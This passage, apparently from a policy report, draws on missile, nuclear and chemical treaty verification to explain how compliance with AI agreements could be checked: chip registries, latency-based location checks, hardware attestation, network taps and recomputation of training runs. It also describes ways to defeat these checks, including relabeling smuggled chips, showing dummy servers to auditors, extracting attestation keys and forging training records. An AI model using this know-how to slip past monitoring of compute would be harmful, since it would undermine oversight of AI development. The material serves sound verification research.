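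Some agreements went further and required a party to display weapons. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the launcher garages at an SS-25 base and display the launchers outside. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply, which left little time to move anything illegal. Under New START, a party could eliminate a bomber by cutting off its wing or tail, or by cutting the fuselage in two, and then had to leave the pieces visible to satellites for 60 days so that the other party could confirm the destruction.

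The treaties also limited the encryption of radio signals from missile tests. During a flight test, a missile transmits measurements such as acceleration and fuel use, called telemetry, so that its engineers can tell what happened. Another country can pick up the same signals and learn how much the missile can lift or how many reentry vehicles it released, unless the owner encrypts them. SALT II barred encryption only when it impeded verification, and the two governments argued for years over when that was. START I replaced this standard with a near-total ban and required the parties to exchange recordings of their flight tests.

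New START required much less. The parties exchanged telemetry for an equal number of launches, at most five a year, and only by mutual agreement. They could accept this partly because flight tests no longer determined how many warheads were counted for each missile.

These protections lapsed with New START in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2025) mentions some experts' proposal that the two countries make a political commitment not to interfere with each other's national technical means, even without a treaty. This commitment would be easy to make and useful to both, but it would not include the declarations that each side used to decide where to point its satellites.

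### Sites that nobody declared

These methods work best on items a party has declared. Before 1991, Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site and building enrichment plants elsewhere.

One of these plants, at Tarmiya, used large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes and needed a great deal of electricity. It had no fence of its own because it stood inside a larger military zone, and buried cables carried its power from a substation several kilometers away, so from above it did not look like a secret weapons plant. American bombers hit Tarmiya during the Gulf War without anyone in Washington knowing what it was for.

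Iraq's defeat gave inspectors far more access than they would have had in peacetime. The Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear program, but the first declaration left out the enrichment work. A defector then described the electromagnetic enrichment project to American officials. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks driving off with the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, and Iraq admitted to the program the following month. The false declaration was useful to the inspectors because the photographs contradicted it, but it took a war, a defector and an unusually strong Security Council resolution to get those photographs.

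The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the agency's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it declares much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, certain research and the export of specialized equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice. The idea is that a secret enrichment plant needs suppliers, and hiding both is harder than hiding the plant alone. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

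A state could cheat on an AI agreement in either of the ways Iraq did, by building an unlisted data center or by running forbidden work in one hall of a site declared for something else. Checks inside the declared site might catch the forbidden work, but catching an unlisted data center depends on outside monitoring and on accounting for the chips.

### A register of chips

A chip registry would apply the New START cycle to AI hardware. Each entry would give the chip's type, identifier, owner and location, and the owner would report every sale, move, breakdown and disposal. The supply chain is a good place to start, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the fast memory that goes with them. A manufacturer's shipping records would serve the same purpose as the 48-hour notice from the missile factory.

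AI chips are harder to account for than missiles because there are far more of them. New START's limit is 800 launchers and bombers, whereas companies sell millions of AI chips. Suppose a registry covers 5 million chips and can confirm the location of 98 percent of them. The other 100,000 are more than three times the 30,000 that could complete a training run just under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. The same 2 percent error in a force of 700 missiles and bombers would be 14. An error rate acceptable for missiles could therefore leave enough chips unaccounted for to complete several frontier training runs.

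Chips are also easier to move. Eight of them fit in a server about the size of a travel trunk, and many legitimate owners resell or relocate their machines. A printed serial number is of little use if someone can peel it off. Some advanced chips have a better identifier, a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer builds into the hardware. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it.

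This also makes a location check possible. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,200 kilometers in total, so the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, although it could be in Malaysia. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so the check suits an owner who wants to show that a chip is where the registry lists it.

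The method fails if someone extracts the key, because a different machine near the server could then answer in the chip's place. A chip that does not answer may be in another country, broken or unplugged. If 1 percent of a million registered chips broke down each year, 10,000 would stop answering for that reason alone. A registry would need a rule requiring owners to hand over dead chips for destruction, much as New START required parties to display the pieces of a bomber.

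The Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported advanced chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built optional software that uses communication delays to estimate where its chips are. An optional tool mainly helps honest customers keep track of their own equipment, but a treaty would need one that a government could not secretly turn off.

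Chip smuggling shows that existing controls fall far short of a complete register. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range means that nobody outside the trade had a reliable count.

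Criminal cases give some idea of the methods. In December 2025 the U.S. Justice Department announced a case against a network that, according to prosecutors, had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Workers in American warehouses had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In another case, announced in March 2026, the defendants had allegedly shown auditors dummy servers while the real ones went to China. Both tricks could work against a registry that relies on labels and physical counts, but not against a check in which each chip has to sign a message with its own key.

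These cases concern American export controls, which China never agreed to and has no reason to help enforce. Under a treaty, China would declare its own chips, and a smuggled chip could become lawful and registered. But chips already smuggled in would be missing from suppliers' records, so a government could leave them off its first declaration with little risk of being contradicted. Chips from China's own factories raise the same problem, because American and Taiwanese companies have no records of them. The unrecorded stock is likely to grow the longer the two sides wait to agree on a starting inventory.

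### Data centers from the outside

If some chips are missing from the register, monitors can still look for the buildings that hold them. AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Suppose each of the 30,000 chips in the training run above needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The run would draw 42 megawatts around the clock, about as much as 35,000 American homes. That requires a substation, rows of cooling equipment and often backup generators, all of which are visible in satellite images.

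A dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how outsiders can use sensors to check a declaration. The AI company xAI powered a large data center there partly with gas turbines. In 2025 the city's mayor said that only 15 of the turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, then released aerial thermal images in which 33 appeared to be hot. That count was significant only because the mayor had given a lower figure.

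The company installed that data center's first 100,000 chips in a disused factory in about four months, which is much less warning than the construction of a missile silo gave. A factory under conversion also looks unchanged from above until the power and cooling equipment arrives.

A data center training a prohibited model can draw as much power as one streaming video, so power draw alone does not reveal what a site is doing. A cheating developer could also use fewer chips for longer. Running 3,750 chips for 744 days does the same amount of computation as running 30,000 for 93 days, and the smaller site would draw about 5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data center. The developer would have to wait two years for the run to finish, however, and a rival might find an agreement worthwhile even if it only slowed violations this much.

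An AI agreement could include a similar non-interference rule, under which the parties would not jam satellites over data centers, place large clusters underground, hide the clusters' power supply, or tamper with the timing of location checks. The rule could allow ordinary roofs, as New START allowed shelters. It could hardly protect intelligence gathering by hacking, because a government would not agree to leave intruders in the networks where its companies keep their model weights.

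### Six layers and the hidden cluster

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, divides the problem of undeclared activity in two. Verifiers need to account for all use of known data centers, and to establish that nobody has a hidden data center, or a large number of chips scattered across many sites, that could be used for violations. The paper covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and it proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

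| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | The clearest view of what chips are doing | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared use | Owners could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
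| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate total computation, while secure chips check samples of the declared work | Owners could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and a likely need for separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Simple, with precedents, and ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
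| Interviews | Questioners look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals | One state may be able to do it alone | More adversarial, and harder for third parties to verify |

The paper concludes that any one layer could verify compliance if states implemented it fully, and that several together would cover for each other's failures. However, it cautions that the three technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. The three that depend on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but nobody knows how much. Satellite images are only a supplement, whereas in nuclear arms control they were the foundation. This seems reasonable, since little of an AI violation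 is visible from orbit.

Hidden clusters are a particular difficulty for the technical layers. A network tap or power meter can monitor only the machine it is attached to, and machines in a secret building won't have one. To find that building, verifiers would have to rely on chip accounting, intelligence or whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden data center has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and these chances are independent. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. If 500 know, it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because a government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the others too. A state can also choose loyal people and tell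 most of them very little, since construction crews, for example, need not know what the building is for. Still, Iraq's electromagnetic program came to light partly through a defector, after satellite images had not been enough to explain it.

### Why a hash is not a serial number

Some proposed AI rules concern model weights instead of chips. A declaration can identify a particular set of weights by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file of any size and 256 bits long in a common version. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code as the first. If a developer declares the hash of a model before a safety test, a verifier can later compute the hash of the model in use and tell whether it is the same file.

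A hash, like a missile's identifier, ties an item to an entry in a declaration, but it cannot be used to count copies because every perfect copy of a file has the same hash. If inspectors find the same identifier on missiles at two bases, they know that one of the missiles is a fake or an undeclared extra. Finding the same hash in two data centers shows only that both have the file.

A developer could also change one weight by an insignificant amount, which would give the model an unrelated hash but leave its behavior the same. A country that wanted another working missile had to build one, and the other side had chances to notice it at the factory, in transit and at the base. By contrast, a model can be copied. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ weights at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes, which someone could copy in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

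For the same reason, a party cannot prove that it has destroyed a model. A bomber cannot fly without a wing, and satellites could observe the severed wing for 60 days. But officials could delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy on another drive.

Running the copies still takes hardware. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, the 800-gigabyte model needs at least ten chips, so a limit on chips also limits how many copies a party can run at once. This helps against a company or an army running thousands of copies, but does little against a single copy on ten chips, which would use about 14 kilowatts and fit easily in an ordinary office.

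## On-site inspection and sampling

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone, so New START let each side send inspectors. They could examine only a few missiles a year out of several hundred. The visits were still useful because the host had to declare how many warheads were on each deployed missile at a base before learning which one the inspectors wanted to see.

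### One inspection at a missile base

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases where the other side kept deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. Up to eight could be Type Two inspections, at places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots and repair plants, or at sites where a party said it had eliminated weapons and facilities it said it had closed. Neither type covered undeclared sites, which the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections can cover.

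An American team going to Russia gave at least 32 hours' notice of its arrival at an agreed airport but did not have to name the base it would inspect. Within four hours of landing, the team leader gave the Russian escorts the name of the base in writing. The base then had an hour to put into effect the restrictions in New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*. Its staff could not remove missiles, mobile launchers or any container large enough to hold one. They also could not open closed silo doors or start adding or removing reentry vehicles. The escorts had 24 hours to bring the team to the base.

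At the base, the escorts declared how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried before the inspectors chose a missile. Russia had learned the name of the base at most an hour before the freeze, too late to take extra warheads off several missiles. If it gave false numbers for some missiles, it risked the inspectors choosing one of them.

The inspectors first confirmed they were at the right silo. The host supplied the satellite navigation receivers, presumably to keep foreign electronics away from its missiles. At the airport, the inspectors tested the receivers at two known points, one chosen by each side, and sealed them in a case. At the silo, the reading had to match the declared coordinates to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 meters north to south.

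The inspectors then watched from within 50 meters as the crew opened the silo. The crew could detach the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, and prepare it out of sight in a closed room. If it did, the inspectors first searched the room for other reentry vehicles, then watched or sealed its exits while the crew worked. The crew could put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle to hide its design. Inspectors could measure any rigid covers beforehand, which made it hard to hide two warheads under one. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered reentry vehicles from no more than five meters away.

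Sometimes a front section also carried an object that the host declared non-nuclear. The host could support that claim with a neutron detector, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. The escort took two background readings at least 50 meters away and averaged them to get a count, B, then took two readings beside the object. The object passed if the average of those two readings was no more than B + 4√B. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140.

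The 4√B term allows for random variation in neutron counts between readings. An average of two readings has a variance of about B/2, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of about B and a standard deviation of √B. A harmless object would therefore fail only if it read four standard deviations too high, which would happen about once in 30,000 tests. The host could shield the real warheads or move them away during the test, so inspectors learned nothing from it about the warheads' design.

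Each side could check the other's neutron detectors rather than having to trust them. If the inspectors brought the detector, the host could examine a sample model for up to 30 days in advance and partly dismantle each set on arrival. The inspectors had similar rights if the host supplied it. Between visits, the detectors stayed in sealed containers at the airport.

The inspectors did not rule on compliance. If an object looked suspicious, they could ask the escort to photograph it with the host's camera, and both sides signed the print for the report.

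### Watching the factory gate

The INF Treaty also let each side station inspectors at one of the other's factories for years to check what came out. The United States chose the plant at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20. In return, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Soviet Union could monitor a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

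The first Soviet team, 22 men, reached Utah on July 2, 1988, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant they monitored each week. The inspectors observed or inspected each vehicle on its way out and could stop, measure and weigh any above a set size. They also walked the two-mile fence at random times to check that nothing left by another route.

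At Votkinsk the Americans installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that produced images of missiles inside rail cars. Both governments had accepted the machine in principle, but a serious dispute arose when Soviet officials objected to how the Americans had installed and first operated it. The Federation of American Scientists records that the two sides settled the dispute with technical and procedural changes, and the machine was running by the end of March 1990.

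Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I from January 1995, according to the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The monitoring ended when START I expired in December 2009, and New START did not provide a replacement for it.

The Magna plant is a useful precedent for AI because a private company, Hercules, owned it. The Federation of American Scientists describes the right to monitor a private plant continuously as extraordinary. The American general in charge of inspections assured the local press that escorts would accompany the Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more." American AI companies would probably want the same assurance.

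The inspectors at Magna could let a car pass because a missile stage would not fit in it. A monitor at a data center's internet connection could not rule out small transfers in the same way, because someone could send model weights out in pieces small enough to pass for ordinary traffic.

### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

The Soviet Union planned to turn some of its SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Each missile traveled in a closed canister on its launcher, and American negotiators worried that a canister declared to contain an SS-25 might hide an SS-20. Gate monitoring could not solve this problem. The SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three, and FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used that difference to tell the missiles apart.

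In the summer of 1989, a special American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s and measured the neutrons coming through the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks for later inspections. When inspectors measured a supposed SS-25, they accepted it if the reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. If the difference was larger, the host had to open the canister. Even if every reading was fine, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

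A 50 percent margin was narrow enough to distinguish the two missiles. If every warhead gave off about the same number of neutrons and the SS-25 benchmark was 100, the test would accept readings from 50 to 150, while an SS-20, with three warheads, would read about 300. The random opening guarded against a host rigging a canister to give the right reading.

This was the only verification provision in the INF Treaty that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia National Laboratories conference paper. Sandia had designed the detector for this purpose, and Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the same kind of measurement under START and New START to show that objects the host declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

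### How much a sample can show

Inspectors who check only some of the items can still calculate their chance of catching a false declaration. If a party declares N items, D of them falsely, and inspectors check n at random, the chance that they miss every false one is

P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts all the samples that the inspectors could draw, and the top counts those with no false item.

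If inspectors randomly check 20 of 100 items and 10 of the 100 are false, they have about a 9.5 percent chance of missing all ten. That chance rises to 32 percent if 5 items are false and 80 percent if only one is. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose widespread cheating than to find a single false item.

Repeated inspections also make detection more likely over time. If 20 missiles in a force of 400 secretly carried an extra warhead, ten random checks a year would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of them in the first year. Over five years, the chance would rise to about 93 percent if the cheating continued unchanged. These figures are only a guide, because real inspectors chose a base first and could use satellite intelligence to decide where to look.

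The IAEA has traditionally aimed for a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity" of the most sensitive kinds of nuclear material. For plutonium that quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. If a store has 100 cans with 2 kilograms each, a thief would have to empty four, and inspectors would have to check 44 cans to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The thief could instead take 80 grams from every can. Every can would then be short, but a quick check might not detect a 4 percent loss, so the agency combines quick checks of many items with precise measurements of a few.

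The formula assumes that the list of items is complete and fixed, that the host cannot predict the choice, and that nothing changes between the choice and the check. Iraq violated the first assumption with its undeclared enrichment plants, which no sample could have included. New START's freeze was meant to protect the third. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognize a false item they check. If they recognize it only half the time, the chance of missing all ten false items in the first example rises from 9.5 to about 34 percent.

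### From missile bases to data centers

Inspections of chips could follow the New START pattern quite closely, because moving thousands of chips takes time. An hour's delay before the freeze would be far too long for inspecting what the chips are computing, because an operator might stop a program and delete its files within seconds of hearing that inspectors had landed. Inspectors would therefore need records that already existed and that the operator could not alter.

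Four methods could contribute to this.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing | A register of chips | Inspectors check a random sample and seal the servers | The sampled chips are where the owner declared them | Simple tools, but no international register |
| Hardware attestation | A hash of the software and a secret key in the chip | The chip signs a report, and the verifier compares it with an approved list | A chip with that key loaded that software | On the market, but vulnerable to physical attack |
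| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A device records the traffic, and the verifier compares it with the declared work | The traffic fits the declared work | Research stage |
| Recomputation | Declared code, data and saved results | Trusted chips repeat a random part of the work | That part gives the declared result | Working trials for inference, open problems for training |

Random sampling suits large inventories because the required sample size depends mostly on the share of missing or fake items and much less on the total. If 1,000 of a data center's 100,000 registered chips are missing or fake, about 300 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per check, ten inspectors could finish in under three hours. If only 100 are missing or fake, the same chance requires almost 3,000 checks. Baker estimates that inspecting large data centers would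 cost at most roughly what states accepted for nuclear nonproliferation. The estimate is rough and assumes that engineers first develop affordable ways to check the hardware.

Seals would give inspectors information about what happened between visits, but they would also interfere with repairs. If 1 percent of the chips at the same 100,000-chip data center fail each year, technicians would have to replace about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Each repair would break a seal, so the parties would need either resident inspectors, as at Votkinsk, or a trustworthy record of repairs.

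When a chip with hardware attestation starts up, built-in code computes a hash of the software the chip is about to run. The chip then signs the hash together with a random number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The verifier can check the hash against an approved list.

Nvidia has offered attestation on its data center chips since the H100 generation, and cloud customers use it to check that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent. Under a treaty, the owner of the machines would be the suspect and would have years to tamper with them in private. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from Intel systems and showed that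 an attacker could use them to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips too. A treaty would need protection against an attacker with physical access, which processor makers generally do not promise.

An approved hash also doesn't show what model was trained, because the same training software can produce very different models from different data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that confirming what code a chip ran, and where the model and data were, is an open research problem, since an owner might disguise them. Each side would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies had designed. The paper suggests scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the published design, which is also an open problem.

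**Network taps.** A large training run spreads a model across thousands of chips that must exchange results. In the simplest arrangement, each copy of a model with 4 × 10¹¹ weights sends about 800 gigabytes of corrections to its weights after every training step. A thousand-word answer to a customer takes up a few kilobytes. If an operator declares that a group of machines is only answering customers, huge, regular exchanges between those machines, recorded by a tap, would contradict the declaration.

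A determined operator could make the difference much smaller by merging results less often or compressing them. Reinforcement learning would also be hard to tell from ordinary service. The more ambitious idea is to use the recorded traffic to prove that the machines did the declared work and nothing else, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as another unsolved problem.

New START's treatment of neutron detectors offers a model for deciding whose network tap to use. Each side could take a sample device apart, and seals would protect the approved ones. But inspectors would have a much harder time showing that a tap had no hidden functions, because it would handle a company's most valuable data at very high speed, while a neutron detector counts particles and displays a number.

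In recomputation, the developer divides a training run into segments and saves the model's weights at the end of each. It gives the verifier hashes of the saved weights, code and data, so the developer cannot swap a file later. The verifier picks some segments at random, and a small group of chips secured by both sides repeats them from the saved weights. If the results match the weights the developer saved, the declared work probably produced those weights. The developer declares everything before it learns what the verifier will check, as the host did under New START.

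The sampling formula applies directly. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has lied about the data in 50 of them, a verifier who repeats 60 randomly chosen segments has about a 4 percent chance of missing every lie. This takes 6 percent of the original computation. For a run on 30,000 chips, the verifier would need 1,800 similar chips for as long as the original run lasted.

Comparing the results is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the answer. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so a repeat can differ slightly from the original even if no one cheated. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a cheater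 can try to keep any changes small enough to be accepted.

*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) presents a method for verifying inference. The machine that runs a model saves a compact fingerprint of its intermediate results, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output. A checker with the same model then recomputes those results and compares them with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even across different types of chips. Prime Intellect then used it while training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, to check work done on outside contributors' machines. These results are encouraging, but the main threat in such systems is a contributor trying to save money, and a state would have far more resources for forging a fingerprint.

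The evidence for training is less reassuring. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed saving intermediate weights so that a verifier could repeat selected steps. Zhang et al. (2022) then showed how to construct a false record that passed the checks with much less computation than honest training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists detecting code and data designed to fool a verifier who repeats only part of the computation as an open problem.

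Recomputation also checks only the work that a developer declares. To detect undeclared work, Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained each one. A sample of 100 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting a secret run on 3,000 of 100,000 chips, provided that the owner could not disable or falsify the snapshots.

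Another way is to compare the total declared work with what the machines could have done. Power meters help, but utilization is uncertain. If the declared work used 40 percent of the peak capacity of 30,000 chips and the verifier thinks they could have reached 50 percent, the gap over 93 days is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the European Union's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

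### What a verified training run leaves open

If all these methods worked, a verifier could establish that particular chips ran the declared code on the declared data and produced a particular file of weights. This would be enough to verify some commitments on inputs, such as a cap on training compute, and would help verify a commitment to test models before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that, whatever the rule, much of the work consists of identifying the models, data and code and then running the desired tests on them. The paper leaves open which tests and limits would address the risks that worry governments.

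*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts the SS-25 measurement with AI verification. Inspectors could compare a physical reading with a standard that experts on both sides accepted, but no comparable reading exists yet for whether an AI system will cause harm. If a treaty banned models that would help an attacker shut down a power grid, inspectors with a perfectly verified training record could identify a model but could not tell from the record whether it would help an attacker do this.

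## Chemicals, biology and technology with lawful uses

Only armed forces own long-range missiles, so inspectors under the strategic treaties seldom had to determine what a missile was for. Chemical inspectors spend most of their time in factories that make inks, plastics and medicines, where almost everything they see is lawful. AI inspectors would face the same situation, because a company can use the same chips to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions.

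### Intention in the law

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, makes the treaty much broader than a ban on a list of chemicals, which is how people often describe it. The treaty text, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, lists permitted purposes that include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity (rocket fuel, for example), and law enforcement.

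The law therefore depends partly on intention. Because a government could lie about its intentions, the definition exempts a chemical only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes." A hospital laboratory might plausibly keep a few milligrams of ricin, a plant toxin, for cancer research, but that research would not explain five kilograms. Although inspectors cannot observe a purpose, they can weigh the stock and judge whether the stated purpose requires that much.

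Quantity limits don't work when the permitted and prohibited quantities are the same. Police in many countries may use the tear gas CS on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 member states had declared that they held riot control agents, according to the OPCW (2025) report on that year. The organization has since confirmed CS in several battlefield samples from Ukraine, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Police forces hold the same chemical lawfully, so the violation lay in where and how someone used it.

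### Three schedules and an ink factory

The definition covers too many substances to inspect them all. For routine checks, the convention lists selected chemicals in three schedules, whose criteria appear in OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals are large-scale industrial products that could also contribute to weapons. A further category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals and might be able to switch to more dangerous ones.

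The treaty's verification annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets a higher threshold for inspecting a plant than for declaring it. *Thresholds*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), lists the inspection thresholds across the categories.

| Category | Example | Declaration above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
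|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Separate, stricter rules; a state may hold 1 tonne in total | Separate, stricter rules |
| Schedule 2A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, other | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a raw material for plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
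| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol is on the list because it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Suppose an ink factory with a single plant used 12 tonnes of it in 2021, 4 tonnes in 2022 and half a tonne in every later year. The factory's obligations depend on the highest annual figure among the previous three calendar years and the plan for the next one. In 2024 that figure was still the 12 tonnes from 2021, so the factory was open to routine inspection. In 2025 it was 4 tonnes, which required a declaration but no longer allowed a routine inspection. In 2026 it was half a tonne, and neither applied. An owner therefore cannot escape inspection by cutting use of the chemical for a single year.

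The factory's declaration must give its address, the building, the plant's capacity, the tonnage, and what the thiodiglycol was for, including the type of product or the country of export. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and plans for the coming year are due 60 days before it starts. If the owner later decides to add activities, the state must declare them at least five days before they begin.

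The tonnage thresholds apply separately to each plant on a site. Two neighboring plants that each used 9 tonnes would have to be declared, but neither would reach the inspection threshold, even though together they used 18 tonnes. A compute limit that applied separately to each data center would have the same weakness.

If the OPCW selects the factory, it gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. They may stay up to 96 hours, and no site of this type receives more than two routine inspections a year. The inspectors check that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, that production and use match the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol.

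Much of this is bookkeeping. If the factory started 2021 with 2 tonnes in its tanks, bought 11 and used 12, it should have had 1 tonne left. If the tanks held only 300 kilograms, the inspectors would ask about the other 700. They would also check the claim that 12 tonnes went into ink against the invoices for ink. The inspectors can examine storage areas, feed lines, the outside of reaction vessels and the waste system, and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. For other parts of the site, the host can insist on managed access, which lets it hide anything unrelated to compliance.

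### How much routine inspection covers

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. Its figures show how often inspectors visit each category of facility and how much time they spend there.

| Category | Plants or sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
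| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

If inspectors chose at random within the last category, each plant would be inspected about once every 32 years on average and would have about a 15 percent chance of an inspection in any five-year period. Coverage is thin, though mostly at the plants that worry governments least. The next year's pattern was similar, with 200 inspections in 39 countries, according to the OPCW.

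Inspectors took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024. Even before the pandemic, the number of inspections with sampling had fallen from eleven in 2015 to six in 2019, and there were none in 2021 or 2022. Most inspections therefore depend on records and on what inspectors can see of the equipment.

The results in 2024 were mostly administrative. Inspectors recorded no formal uncertainties about compliance, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. Three teams arrived at plants that did not qualify for inspection because the declarations contained errors.

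Trade records were worse. When one member exports a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical to another, the exporter's and importer's figures should agree. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold in 2023, or about 70 percent. Most are presumably clerical, since 89 countries were involved and few can have been hiding weapons. But a real diversion would be hard to notice among so many false alarms. A chip registry that compared exporters' records with importers' would need far cleaner data from the start.

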